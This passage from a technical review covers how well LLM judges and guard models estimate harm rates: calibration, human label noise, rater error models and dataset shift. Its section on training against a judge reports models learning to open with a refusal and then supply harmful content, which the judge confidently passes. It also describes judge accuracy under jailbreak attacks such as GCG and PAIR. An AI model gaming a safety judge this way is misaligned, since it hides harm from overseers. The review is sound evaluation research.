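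Suppose a judge gives 900 responses in a labelled sample a score of 0.02 and the other 100 a score of 0.95. People find that 36 of the 900 are harmful (4%), and 70 of the 100 (70%). The judge is overconfident in both directions, and the true harm rate is 10.6%. Choosing the corrections that minimise the loss described above gives these results:

| Scores | Low group | High group | ECE | Mean score |
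|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.043 | 11.3% |
| Temperature scaling, T = 1.38 | 0.056 | 0.894 | 0.034 | 14.0% |
| Platt scaling | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0 | 10.6% |

Temperature scaling lowered the ECE but made the estimated harm rate less accurate. The two groups' errors had nearly cancelled before scaling. Pulling the scores towards 0.5 raised the low group's and lowered the high group's, and the increase had more effect on the harm rate because the low group is nine times as large. Scaling wouldn't have changed the number of flags at a threshold of 0.5, since dividing the log-odds by the temperature never moves a score across 0.5.

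Platt scaling got the rate right because fitting its added constant to minimise this loss always makes the corrected scores average to the harm rate of the labelled sample. Isotonic regression has the same property, and here it would give the same scores as Platt scaling. Either is a safer choice than temperature scaling for estimating a harm rate, provided the labelled sample resembles the population.

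A judge that is calibrated on average can still be overconfident about one kind of content and underconfident about another. Multicalibration addresses this problem.

### Guard models on public benchmarks

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test of guard models' calibration in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They tested nine openly available models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on 12 public datasets. Each dataset tests whether a guard recognises either harmful prompts or harmful responses. They took scores from the verdict tokens and computed the confidence version of ECE with 15 equal-width bins.

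The average error was large for every model. It ranged from 14.4% (WildGuard) to 28.5% (the first Llama-Guard) on prompts, and from 11.4% (MD-Judge) to 28.0% (a classifier made for HarmBench) on responses. Several models, including WildGuard and Llama-Guard-3, gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence.

These averages hide large differences between datasets. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another. The highest ECE, 68.1%, was for Llama-Guard on HarmBench prompts. That set contains only harmful prompts, so even a guard that was perfectly calibrated on a mix of harmful and harmless prompts would look miscalibrated on it.

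The direction of Llama-Guard-3's errors also changed between test sets. On WildGuardMix responses, it missed 36% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the harmless ones. On HarmBench responses, it missed 4% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless ones. An evaluator who measured the bias on one set and used it to correct the harm rate on the other would have moved that rate in the wrong direction.

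Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, made the guards' calibration worse. Their ECE ranged from 35% to 69% when they classified jailbreak prompts, and from 12% to 31% when they classified the responses to those prompts. WildGuard was good at spotting jailbreak prompts, with an F1 score of 92.8%, but its probabilities were still unreliable, with an ECE of 34.9%.

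Calibration depended on which model had written the response, which is the most worrying result for comparisons between AI systems. Llama-Guard's ECE was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on those from Solar. If a judge's scores are too high for one model and too low for another, it could rank them wrongly. But Liu and colleagues had only 33 to 69 responses from each model, so some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance.

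One experiment suggests why the writer of a response matters. Researchers replaced responses with a blank space, which can't be harmful. On average, the three Llama-Guard models rated these blanks about 62% likely to be safe after a safe prompt, but only 16–29% after an unsafe one. The models were partly judging the prompt instead of the response. This could inflate the harm rate of a model that responds harmlessly to dangerous requests.

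The repairs helped only a little. Liu and colleagues chose each guard's temperature on XSTest and applied it to the other datasets. Llama-Guard's average ECE on responses fell from 22.7% to 19.4%, but MD-Judge's rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. They also tried *contextual calibration*, which requires no labels. It measures a guard's bias towards one label on an empty input and divides that bias out of its other scores. This slightly improved calibration on prompts for five of six guards, but it nearly tripled MD-Judge's ECE on responses, to 33.3%. A third method, which estimates the bias from a batch of unlabelled items, was no more reliable.

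Choosing the temperature on labeled examples from the same dataset worked better. A temperature chosen on just 100 WildGuardMix examples lowered Llama-Guard-3's ECE on that dataset's test responses from 11.1% to 8.6%, while the temperature from XSTest had raised it to 13.0%.

### Newer judges

Studies from 2026 report smaller errors for some designs, although differences in material and method make the figures hard to compare directly:

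| Source of the score | Judge | Task | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict token | Qwen3Guard (Lek and colleagues) | Harm | 13.8% |
| Which label better explains the whole text | LLaDA-Guard (Lek and colleagues) | Harm | 8.8% |
| Classifier attached to a language model | ResponseGuard (Na) | Harm | 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling |
| Stated confidence, basic prompt | Ten general-purpose models (Hsiao) | Factual faithfulness | 8–18% |
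| Stated confidence, improved prompt | The same ten models (Hsiao) | Factual faithfulness | 3–14% |

Trained classifiers that output a probability directly are well calibrated. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a classifier that judges whether answers are correct was nearly perfectly calibrated after temperature scaling with T = 1.75.

Hsiao improved the judge's stated confidence by telling it that it had been overconfident in past evaluations and by having it argue both sides before deciding. The warning accounted for nearly all of the improvement, cutting the calibration error by about four points, while the debate alone barely changed it. The warning is easy to add, but its effect shows how much stated confidence depends on the prompt. Adding one sentence to the prompt can therefore also change a harm rate computed from the judge's scores.

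Researchers disagree about whether stated confidence or token probabilities are more accurate. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that models trained with reinforcement learning usually do worse when stating their confidence. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found the opposite for a judge choosing between two answers. When token probabilities favoured the first answer, they gave it a 98% chance of being better on average, but it was better only 61% of the time. When the judge stated its confidence instead, the average was 88% and the answer was better 76% of the time. Differences in method may partly explain the conflict, since *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that such comparisons read token probabilities in different ways or don't state the procedure. An evaluator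 therefore has to test both methods on the judge and material in question.

Calibration also varies across specialised subjects. *ExpGuard* (2026) tested two versions of the guard model Aegis on financial, medical and legal responses. On medical responses, the stricter version had its lowest ECE of the three subjects (7.1%) and the more permissive version had its highest (17.0%).

### A well-calibrated judge with a blind spot

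Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, studied a judge with far better calibration than most. Jev is a commercial model that answers a fixed question, such as whether a response meaningfully helps cause harm, with only a probability. On 1,609 human-labelled responses from WildGuardTest, its ECE was 0.014, compared with 0.049 for Llama-Guard-3 and 0.056 for WildGuard. (Liu and colleagues had measured 0.111 and 0.159 for those two guards on nearly the same responses, which shows how much an ECE can depend on the way a study computes it.)

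The team wanted to know when they could accept Jev's verdicts without consulting another judge. They treated a verdict as confident if Jev gave it a probability of at least 0.93. This was the lowest threshold at which confident verdicts were at least 95% accurate on 100 calibration examples. Less certain verdicts, 19.4% of the total, would go to a stronger judge.

Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses (11.2%) and confidently flagged none of the harmless ones, so all of its confident errors understated harm.

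This is compatible with excellent calibration. Jev was confident about roughly 1,300 responses. If 1,200 of those were passes with an average score of 0.025, we would expect 30 of them to be harmful even if the judge were perfectly calibrated. A calibrated judge's misses are as common as its scores imply, but its false alarms won't necessarily balance them.

The mean score can still be right despite the misses, but counting verdicts distorts the harm rate because it leaves out the small probability that each passed response is harmful. Even if the stronger judge decided every uncertain case correctly, the count would include only 237 of the 267 harmful responses, giving a harm rate of 14.7% instead of 16.6%. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would cut the confident misses to 1.9% of harmful responses, but the stronger judge would then have to review 63% of all responses.

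Adding more judges might not help much, because a panel of these judges would often be unanimous and wrong. When each guard model was also allowed to defer its least certain 19.4% of verdicts, Llama-Guard-3 confidently missed 29 harmful responses and WildGuard missed 33. Of the 30 responses Jev missed, Llama-Guard-3 also missed 15 and WildGuard missed 16. If their errors were independent, Llama-Guard-3 and Jev would have shared about three misses.

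The blind spot remained when Jev's developer released a new version. The team rescored all 4,324 test items with it, for 14 cents. The two versions agreed on at least 98% of verdicts in every dataset, and the new one had 29 confident misses and still no confident false alarms. The update had a much smaller effect than the judge upgrade that made MagicSchool AI's pass rate collapse, but an evaluator can only know that an update is harmless by rescoring labelled items.

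### Training a model against its judge

Lee, Moon and colleagues then used Jev to train two small language models, rewarding responses to which Jev gave a low probability of harm. Such training could teach a model to produce harmful responses that Jev misses. To check for this, they also scored the responses with two judges that were not used in training, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b.

In all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, harmful responses that Jev confidently passed became rarer, as measured by Qwen3Guard. In the main run, they fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts. Harmful responses overall fell faster, from 10.3% to 3.0%, so the share of them that Jev confidently passed rose from 14% to 18%. Because Jev had become slightly less sensitive to the harm that remained, an evaluator using the sensitivity measured before training would have overstated the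 improvement.

Turning the same probabilities into a yes/no reward had a worse effect. The share of responses that were harmful but that the judge confidently passed rose from 2.4% to 3.9% in one run and from 2.0% to 3.7% in the other. The models' attack success rate on HarmBench still fell from 29% to about 16%, so someone looking only at that benchmark would have missed the increase.

Training against WildGuard produced the largest shift. Of the responses that gpt-oss-120b judged harmful, the share that WildGuard confidently passed rose from 10% to 66% in one run and from 9% to 59% in the other. Many of the responses that gpt-oss-120b flagged began with a refusal and then supplied the requested content. If a developer trained a model against a judge and then used the same judge to measure the model's harm rate, the measurement could miss most of the remaining harm.

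All of these training figures depend on other judges' harm labels, which turned out to overstate harm. Two people labelled 200 responses from two of the runs that used Jev's probability as the reward. Of 60 that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, they found only 13.3% harmful. The team concluded that the reference judges had overstated the level of confident misses seven- to ninefold. Nobody checked the yes/no or WildGuard runs this way, so the increases there are less certain.

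The audit confirmed that other models share some of Jev's misses. It found ten harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-4o mini caught none of them, and two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught at most one. But the human labels were unreliable. The two annotators agreed only slightly better than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.21), and they never both called the same confident miss harmful.

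## Errors in the human labels used as the standard

The number of Jev's confident misses that were real depends on which of the two annotators an evaluator believes. Every measured sensitivity or false positive rate has this problem to some degree, because it compares the judge with human labels, which also contain errors. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that if evaluators treat human labels as the truth, the judge's error rates only measure its agreement with the annotators.

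### Slips, bias and disagreement

Some wrong labels come from careless raters. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 people in the United States rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. The team removed 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label or finishing suspiciously fast.

Other annotators work carefully but repeatedly make the same mistake. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the DICES ratings by fitting a small set of rules to each person's labels and comparing them with rules fitted to expert labels. The task was to judge the chatbot's last response, but some raters marked harmless responses as unsafe because the user had said something harmful. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and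 Swanda, 2026) reports a similar pattern at Cisco, which sells AI security products, where annotators flagged death threats with no identifiable target, against the written policy.

Annotators who understand the task can also disagree about what is harmful. In some DICES conversations, the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging an offensive user. The experts called this safe, some raters called it unsafe, and the instructions didn't settle which label was correct. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish such gaps in the policy from differences in values, but acknowledge that the distinction isn't sharp, since filling a gap often means choosing whose values to follow.

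A label of "harmful" looks the same whether it came from a slip or from confusing instructions. But extra annotators help mainly with slips. If the instructions are confusing, the next annotator will probably misread them too.

### What label noise does to a judge's measured errors

Annotators have a sensitivity and a false positive rate just as judges do. With Se_H and FPR_H for these, the share of responses they label harmful is

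r = Se_H·θ + FPR_H·(1 − θ)

Let v be the share of "harmful" labels that are right, which is Se_H·θ / r, and let w be the share of "harmless" labels that are wrong. The responses labelled harmful are then a mixture. The judge flags the truly harmful ones at its real sensitivity and the mislabelled ones at its false positive rate. If its mistakes are unrelated to the annotators' mistakes,

measured Se = v·Se + (1 − v)·FPR

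measured FPR = w·Se + (1 − w)·FPR

Random noise in the labels therefore pulls the two measured rates towards each other and makes a useful judge look worse than it is.

When harm is rare, mislabeling even a small share of harmless responses as harmful greatly lowers a judge's measured sensitivity. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 responses are harmful, and annotators catch all of them but also label 2% of the harmless ones harmful. That adds 1,980 false labels, so about two thirds of the 2,980 "harmful" labels are wrong. A perfect judge flags only the 1,000 harmful responses, so it appears to miss the other 1,980, and its measured sensitivity is 34% instead of 100%.

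| True harm rate | Share labelled harmful | Measured sensitivity of a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 98% |
| 10% | 11.8% | 85% |
| 1% | 2.98% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 5% |

Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated the same problem in radiology. With 10% of patients ill and labels that had perfect sensitivity but 90% specificity, a perfect diagnostic model had a measured sensitivity of only about 53%. With 90% of patients ill, labels that missed 10% of the ill patients lowered the perfect model's measured specificity to about 53%.

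Sensitivity is normally useful because it doesn't depend on how common harm is. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* shows that it does when the reference labels contain errors. A judge's measured sensitivity could be 98% on a benchmark and 34% on a sample of traffic where harm is rarer, even if the judge and the annotators were equally accurate on both.

The judge in the running example would have a measured sensitivity of 32% on the 1% sample, instead of its true 90%. Its measured false positive rate would still be 3%. An evaluator who used those two figures to correct the judge's reported rate of 3.87% would get 2.98%, which is the annotators' rate. A larger labelled sample would make that figure more precise but no closer to 1%.

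Some correction methods treat human labels as correct by definition. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2025) combine model and human labels to estimate quantities such as the share of news articles with a political slant. They define the target as the value that human labels would give if people labelled everything. That seems reasonable for politeness, another of their examples, because politeness is arguably whatever people perceive as polite. It is less obviously right for harm, because a response that explains how to make a dangerous chemical is dangerous whether or not the annotator recognises the chemical.

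A partial solution is to measure a test's false positives where the disease is rare and its misses where the disease is common. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) attributes this suggestion to Greenberg and Jekel. With the annotators above, the example judge's measured sensitivity would be 88% on a set that was half harmful, close to the true 90%. But the method assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on both sets, and Llama-Guard-3's error rates changed a lot between test sets.

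Agreement between annotators doesn't measure how accurate the labels are either. If two of these annotators made mistakes independently, with the same error rates on both sets, their Cohen's kappa would be 0.33 on the 1% sample and 0.96 on a half-harmful set. High agreement can also be misleading. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) notes that two annotators who always gave the wrong answer to a yes/no question would agree perfectly.

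### Voting and adjudication

The usual remedy is to have several people label each response and take the majority vote. If three annotators each wrongly flag 2% of harmless responses, and their errors are independent, the majority will wrongly flag only 0.12%. In the example, the false labels drop from 1,980 to 117, and a perfect judge's measured sensitivity rises from 34% to 90%.

Voting removes far fewer errors when annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose half of each annotator's false positives come from harmless responses that every annotator mistakes for harmful. The majority would still mislabel about 1,020 harmless responses, and the perfect judge would appear to miss half the harm.

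Taking a majority vote can change the measured harm rate even when raters make no mistakes. If 40% of people would call each of 1,000 responses harmful, averaging the labels gives a rate of 40%, while taking the majority vote gives zero. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES consistently objected to some conversations that the overall majority called safe. A dataset that records only the majority vote omits those objections.

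Another option is *adjudication*, in which a further person decides the disputed cases. *DisaBench* (2026), a benchmark for harms to disabled people, shows how much the measured harm rate can depend on that person. Annotators disagreed on 143 of 525 pairs of prompts and responses. Where they agreed, the harm rate was 17.5%. A fifth rater then called 57 of the disputed pairs harmful and 86 safe, which raised the overall rate to 23.6%. Other adjudicators could have produced anything from 12.8%, by calling every disputed pair safe, to 40%, by calling them all harmful. Leaving out the disputed pairs would have removed the group with the higher harm rate, at least by the adjudicator's labels.

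Adjudication also misses every response that the first annotators got wrong together, since nobody sends it on.

### Estimating rater errors without a gold standard

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for estimating raters' error rates in patient records when nobody knows the right answers. Applied to harm labels, the method starts with a rough guess at the right labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates each rater's error rates against that guess. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each response is harmful, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. The average of the final probabilities is an estimate of θ.

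This can overturn a majority. Passonneau and Carpenter give an example that works just as well with harm. Suppose 20% of responses are harmful, and three raters have these error rates:

| Rater | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | Harmful |
| B | 65% | 30% | Harmful |
| C | 90% | 20% | Harmless |

The chance of these verdicts is 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 if the response is harmful and 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 if it is harmless. Multiplying these by 0.2 and 0.8 gives 0.00975 and 0.0768, so the response has an 11% chance of being harmful. Raters A and B raise too many false alarms for their votes to outweigh C's.

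Hui and Walter showed that two raters can be enough if they label two populations. Two yes/no labels have four possible combinations, whose shares add up to 1, so one population provides three independent numbers. But there are five unknowns: the harm rate and two error rates for each rater. A second population adds three more numbers and only one more unknown, its own harm rate, as long as the raters' error rates stay the same. With six numbers and six unknowns, the equations have a solution, provided the two harm rates differ. (They actually have two solutions, but one of them usually implies that the raters are worse than chance.)

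Hui and Walter applied this method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, in a school district where about 3% of people were infected and a sanatorium where about 72% were. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. A study of patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture gave very similar figures, 3.0% and 3.3%.

An AI evaluator could treat a human annotator and a judge as the two tests. But both methods assume that raters err independently given the truth. Among harmless responses, for example, the judge must be no more likely to flag the ones a person wrongly flags than the rest. Hui and Walter thought this assumption reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. It is less plausible for a person and a judge, because both read the same text.

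### When people and judges make the same mistakes

The alarming phrases that mislead guard models seem to mislead people too, such as the Cisco annotators who flagged death threats with no target. A harmless crime story could easily mislead both annotators and guard models.

A judge's measured sensitivity depends heavily on whether its mistakes coincide with the annotators'. In the earlier example, the annotators wrongly flagged 2% of harmless responses, and the judge's measured sensitivity was 32% when the two sets of mistakes were independent. If the judge's 2,970 false alarms instead include all 1,980 responses that the annotators mislabelled, it flags 2,880 of the 2,980 responses labelled harmful, and its measured sensitivity is 97%. Its measured precision is 74%, although only 23% of its flags are correct. The actual error rates of the judge and the annotators are the same in both cases.

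Medical researchers have studied this problem in diagnostic tests. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which a new test catches 80% of cases and the reference test catches only half. If the two tests' errors are independent, the new test's measured sensitivity is the correct 80%, but if their results among ill patients have a correlation of 0.4, it rises to 96%. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested several methods of correcting for a flawed reference, and all performed poorly when errors were correlated.

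Evaluators can create the same correlation by showing annotators the judge's verdict before they label. Suppose an annotator would label every response correctly alone, but accepts the judge's verdict without much thought half the time. With the example judge, this annotator would label 2,435 responses harmful, of which the judge had flagged 2,385. The judge's measured sensitivity would be 98%, and the harm rate estimated from the human labels would be 2.4% instead of 1%. The 50% is invented for illustration, but evaluators can avoid this error with no extra work by hiding the verdict.

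Using several language models as raters doesn't make the ratings independent either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine on a task unrelated to harm and found that they carried about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Asking one model repeatedly is worse, since *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings from the same model carried only as much information as one to two independent ratings. A standard statistical model that assumed independence counted the repeated mistakes as confirmation, so it underestimated the error rates and gave margins of error that were too narrow.

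If evaluators drop the assumption altogether, a panel's votes alone are compatible with any harm rate from 0 to 100%, as Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*. This is because the votes might be unrelated to harm, and evaluators can't rule that out from the votes themselves. Evidence from outside the panel narrows the range. If trusted labels show that a judge catches at least 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flags at most 3.5% of harmless ones, a reported rate of 3.87% means that the true rate is between 0.4% and 4.8%. That range is wide, but it holds regardless of how the errors are correlated.

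### How much annotators disagree

In DICES, 104 raters remained after the team removed the careless ones. Their majority vote differed from the expert label on 34% of conversations. Of all the conversations, 30% were called unsafe only by the experts and 4% only by the crowd, so the expert harm rate was 26 percentage points higher. The conversations were deliberately adversarial, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary traffic. The expert labels are also less reliable than they sound, because one expert chose each label and five others then checked it, presumably knowing what the first had chosen.

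More recent studies find similar problems with fewer annotators. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) had two people label the same pairs of prompts and responses. They agreed on 92.6%, with a kappa of 0.66, which many papers would report as good agreement. But one called 161 pairs harmful and the other 103. The agreement figures imply a sample of about 1,050 pairs, so their harm rates were roughly 15% and 10%. The judge flagged 163 pairs, so it looks almost unbiased compared with the first annotator but overstates harm by more than half compared with the second.

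Other annotators can also disagree with many published labels. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had annotators relabel 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset used to train and test guard models. The new labels contradicted the old ones on 28% of the prompts. The team had picked prompts that were hard for a classifier to decide, so the figure for the whole dataset is surely lower. But a judge's calibration near the threshold depends on exactly these prompts.

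Language models don't settle which labels are correct, because their own labels differ. When Oesterling and colleagues had five models label responses about drugs and weapons, any two gave different labels to 10–20% of the responses.

Annotators don't always disagree this much. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated how harmful responses were on a five-point scale, and their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was about 0.80. Agreement also seems to depend on the type of harm. *DisaBench* had an average kappa of 0.31, but its annotators agreed much more about physical harm than about responses that might express pity.

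### One harm rate or several

Berlin and Swanda argue that most disagreement is a sign of an unfinished policy. They propose adding rulings on borderline cases until careful readers reach the same verdict. The resulting policies are long (the one on harassment has more than 300 lines), and Berlin and Swanda think people can't keep that much in mind while labelling, so they have language models apply the policy while humans decide what it should say.

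One study compared three people with three models from different companies, all applying the same policies to 392 conversations. The table shows how many conversations per 1,000 did not get a unanimous label for the user's intent.

| Category | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 84 |

The models were clearly more consistent on non-violent crime, but consistent labels can still be wrong, and models from different companies can share blind spots. Labeling with a precise policy also measures only the rate under that policy. When the same model applied different definitions of non-violent crime to these conversations, the labels from any two definitions differed on 209 to 587 of every 1,000 conversations. A company can choose one definition and measure its rate well, but other people may have good reasons to prefer another.

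Aroyo and colleagues object to the idea of a single right answer. They argue that safety depends on culture and social experience, and that datasets should keep every rater's label so that researchers can compare groups. In one DICES conversation, a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which might count as medical advice. Most college-educated raters called it unsafe, while most raters with a high school education or less called it safe, and it's hard to see which group made an error.

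Not all differences between raters are differences in values, which weakens this position. Some DICES raters judged the user's words instead of the chatbot's, and a range that included their labels would present a misunderstanding as a point of view. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere beliefs from noise needs more work. Oesterling and colleagues warn against using group patterns to predict what any individual will think.

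The two positions can be combined. A harm rate needs a written policy, because without one nobody can tell a labeling mistake from a difference of opinion, and the Cisco results suggest that a more detailed policy helps. But where careful annotators still disagree after reading the policy, a single rate depends on someone's choice between their readings and doesn't show that choice. Reporting the rate under both a strict and a lenient reading would show it, and the labels needed for this often already exist. For example, if the limit were 12% harmful responses, a model would pass under the labels of the annotator whose rate was 10% and fail under those of the annotator whose rate was 15%.

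## How judge errors change with the material being judged

A judge's error rates depend on what it is judging. Llama-Guard-3, for example, missed a far larger share of the harmful responses in one public test set than in another. An evaluator who measures a judge's errors on one batch of material and then uses the judge on another needs to know how the two differ, because the type of difference determines which measurements become unreliable.

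### Three kinds of change

*Label shift* is a change in the share of items that are harmful, without a change in what harmful or harmless items look like. Suppose a company bans a representative half of the accounts that misuse its chatbot. Harmful conversations become rarer, but those that remain read like the earlier ones. The judge works only from the text, so it flags the same fraction of harmful conversations as before and the same fraction of harmless ones, which means its sensitivity and specificity stay fixed. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, gives the formal argument that if the texts within each class have the same distribution as before, so does anything computed from them, including scores and flags. However, a conversation with a given score is now less likely to be harmful, because harmful conversations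 make up a smaller share of the total.

*Covariate shift* is a change in the kind of material, while the chance that an item with given content is harmful stays the same. Suppose a chatbot gives two kinds of response. Of the blatant ones, 90% are harmful, and the judge scores them 0.9. Of the borderline ones, 30% are harmful, and the judge scores them 0.3. The company then attracts new users who ask vaguer questions, and borderline responses become much more common:

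| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of borderline responses | 50% | 90% |
| True harm rate | 60% | 36% |
| Mean score | 60% | 36% |
| Share flagged at a threshold of 0.5 | 50% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 12.5% | 1.6% |

The mean score is still correct, because each score is right for its kind of response. But sensitivity has dropped by two thirds, although the judge is unchanged. An evaluator who relied on the old error rates would expect the judge to flag at least 12.5% of responses even if none were harmful, and would conclude from a flag rate of only 10% that the harm had disappeared.

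The mean score stays accurate as the mix of content changes only if the judge is calibrated for each kind of content. If its scores are too high for one kind and too low for another, the errors may cancel in one mix but not in the next. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, add that a classifier's probabilities may be inaccurate for material that was rare in its training data and later becomes common.

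The third kind is a change in the definition of harm, which machine-learning researchers call *concept shift*. A company might decide that giving exact doses of prescription drugs, which it used to allow, now counts as harmful. Even if the conversations stay the same, some move from the harmless class to the harmful one. Sensitivity, specificity and the chance of harm given content can all change at once. If the judge's instructions stay the same, its scores do too, so someone has to label responses under the new definition to detect the effect.

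Real changes rarely fit one of these descriptions exactly. Label shift requires harmful items to look as they did before, and González and colleagues consider this hard to achieve or verify in practice. In their example, ecologists group plankton species into broad classes, and when a class becomes more common, the cause is often a single species within it.

The "harmful" class also covers many kinds of harm. Suppose a judge catches 95% of harmful responses about weapons but only 50% of those that help with scams. If weapons account for 80% of harmful responses and scams for the rest, the judge's overall sensitivity is 86%. If a wave of scams reverses those proportions, sensitivity falls to 59%. An evaluator who saw only the total might mistake this for label shift and keep using the 86% figure.

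### From half harmful to 5% harmful

Many test sets are about half harmful material, but ordinary traffic contains far less. If the two differ only in that proportion (label shift), a judge that makes any mistakes can't be calibrated on both.

Let m₁ be the judge's average score for harmful responses and m₀ its average score for harmless ones. Label shift leaves both unchanged. If the judge is calibrated on a set where half the responses are harmful, its mean score there is 50%:

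0.5·m₁ + 0.5·m₀ = 0.5, so m₁ = 1 − m₀

Where 5% of responses are harmful, its mean score is

0.05·m₁ + 0.95·m₀ = 0.05 + 0.9·m₀

This equals the true rate of 5% only if m₀ is zero, which means the judge scores every harmless response 0 and every harmful one 1. A judge that gives harmless responses an average score of 0.1, which is quite good, would produce an estimated harm rate of 14%.

The errors in individual scores are predictable. When the share of harmful material falls from 50% to 5%, the overall odds of harm fall from 1:1 to 1:19, so the odds of harm at every score shrink by a factor of 19.

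| Score, calibrated at 50% harmful | Share harmful when the rate is 5% |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 84% |
| 0.9 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.6% |

González and colleagues measured this effect on Amazon reviews, which they classified as favourable or unfavourable. When the share of favourable reviews was about the same in the training data and the test sample, counting the classifier's labels gave an average error of 3.5 percentage points. When the shares differed by 50 points, the error was about 17 points. Averaging the classifier's probabilities instead gave a similar error of 16 points.

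A judge can stay calibrated when the share of harmful material falls from 50% to 5%. This happens if the judge was calibrated for each kind of material and only the mix of kinds changed, as with the chatbot's new users. Other causes can ruin calibration, so the evaluator has to know why the rate fell, which the scores alone may not show.

### Four judges on responses to attacks

Researchers often check a judge on ordinary harmful and harmless responses and then use it to evaluate attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tests whether the judge's accuracy carries over. The paper lists three ways the new material may differ from the material in the original check: the attack, the model that wrote the response and the subject of the request.

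The researchers took 100 requests from HarmBench and collected responses from four openly available models (Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-27B and Qwen-3-32B). They sent the requests either directly or through one of four attacks (GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, Best-of-N and PAIR). StrongREJECT scored the responses, and people labelled 6,642 of those it flagged. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and hired labellers through Labelbox for the other 4,272.

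They then compared the human labels with the verdicts of four other judges: Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's own classifier, JailJudge and Llama-Guard-3. The main comparison used 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for every pairing of model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. Many of the results were close to 50%. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% for responses from Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for those from Gemma-27B. Across all requests, the judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a caption.

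A badly chosen threshold could produce results like these, so the team also measured the *AUROC*, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a judge scores a random harmful response above a random harmless one. A perfect judge gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. On Llama-3.1-8B's responses, JailJudge got between 0.48 (for GCG-REINFORCE) and 0.64 (for GCG), so no threshold would have made it a good judge of them.

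Consulting several judges didn't solve the problem. For some requests, the four judges were nearly unanimous and still mostly wrong. The team also checked how accurate each judge was on the responses that the other three had all got wrong. If their mistakes were independent, each judge would do about as well on these as usual. But for three of the judges, the paper gives accuracies of 17–30% on these responses, compared with 51–59% overall.

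### How far the result reaches

The finding applies to difficult cases, because StrongREJECT had removed the responses it scored as safe, including most of the plain refusals that any judge would classify correctly. Suppose it had selected the 6,642 labelled responses from a million, and another judge wrongly flagged half of the 5,205 harmless ones among them but no other harmless response. That judge's false positive rate would be 50% on the labelled set but about 0.26% over the whole million, which is lower than that of any judge discussed so far.

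This doesn't make attack success rates accurate, because they count only flagged responses. If the second judge also flagged half of the 1,437 harmful responses in the set, only 22% of its flags in that set would be correct.

The study also doesn't measure how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the responses it passed. If one in 10,000 of the other 993,358 responses in the example were harmful, StrongREJECT would have caught 94% of the harmful responses. If one in 100 were harmful, it would have caught 13%. The paper corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, and in one comparison this moves Best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least. The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add the harmful responses the judge missed, so it can only lower a rate. To estimate the misses, the team would also have needed to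 label a random sample of the responses StrongREJECT passed.

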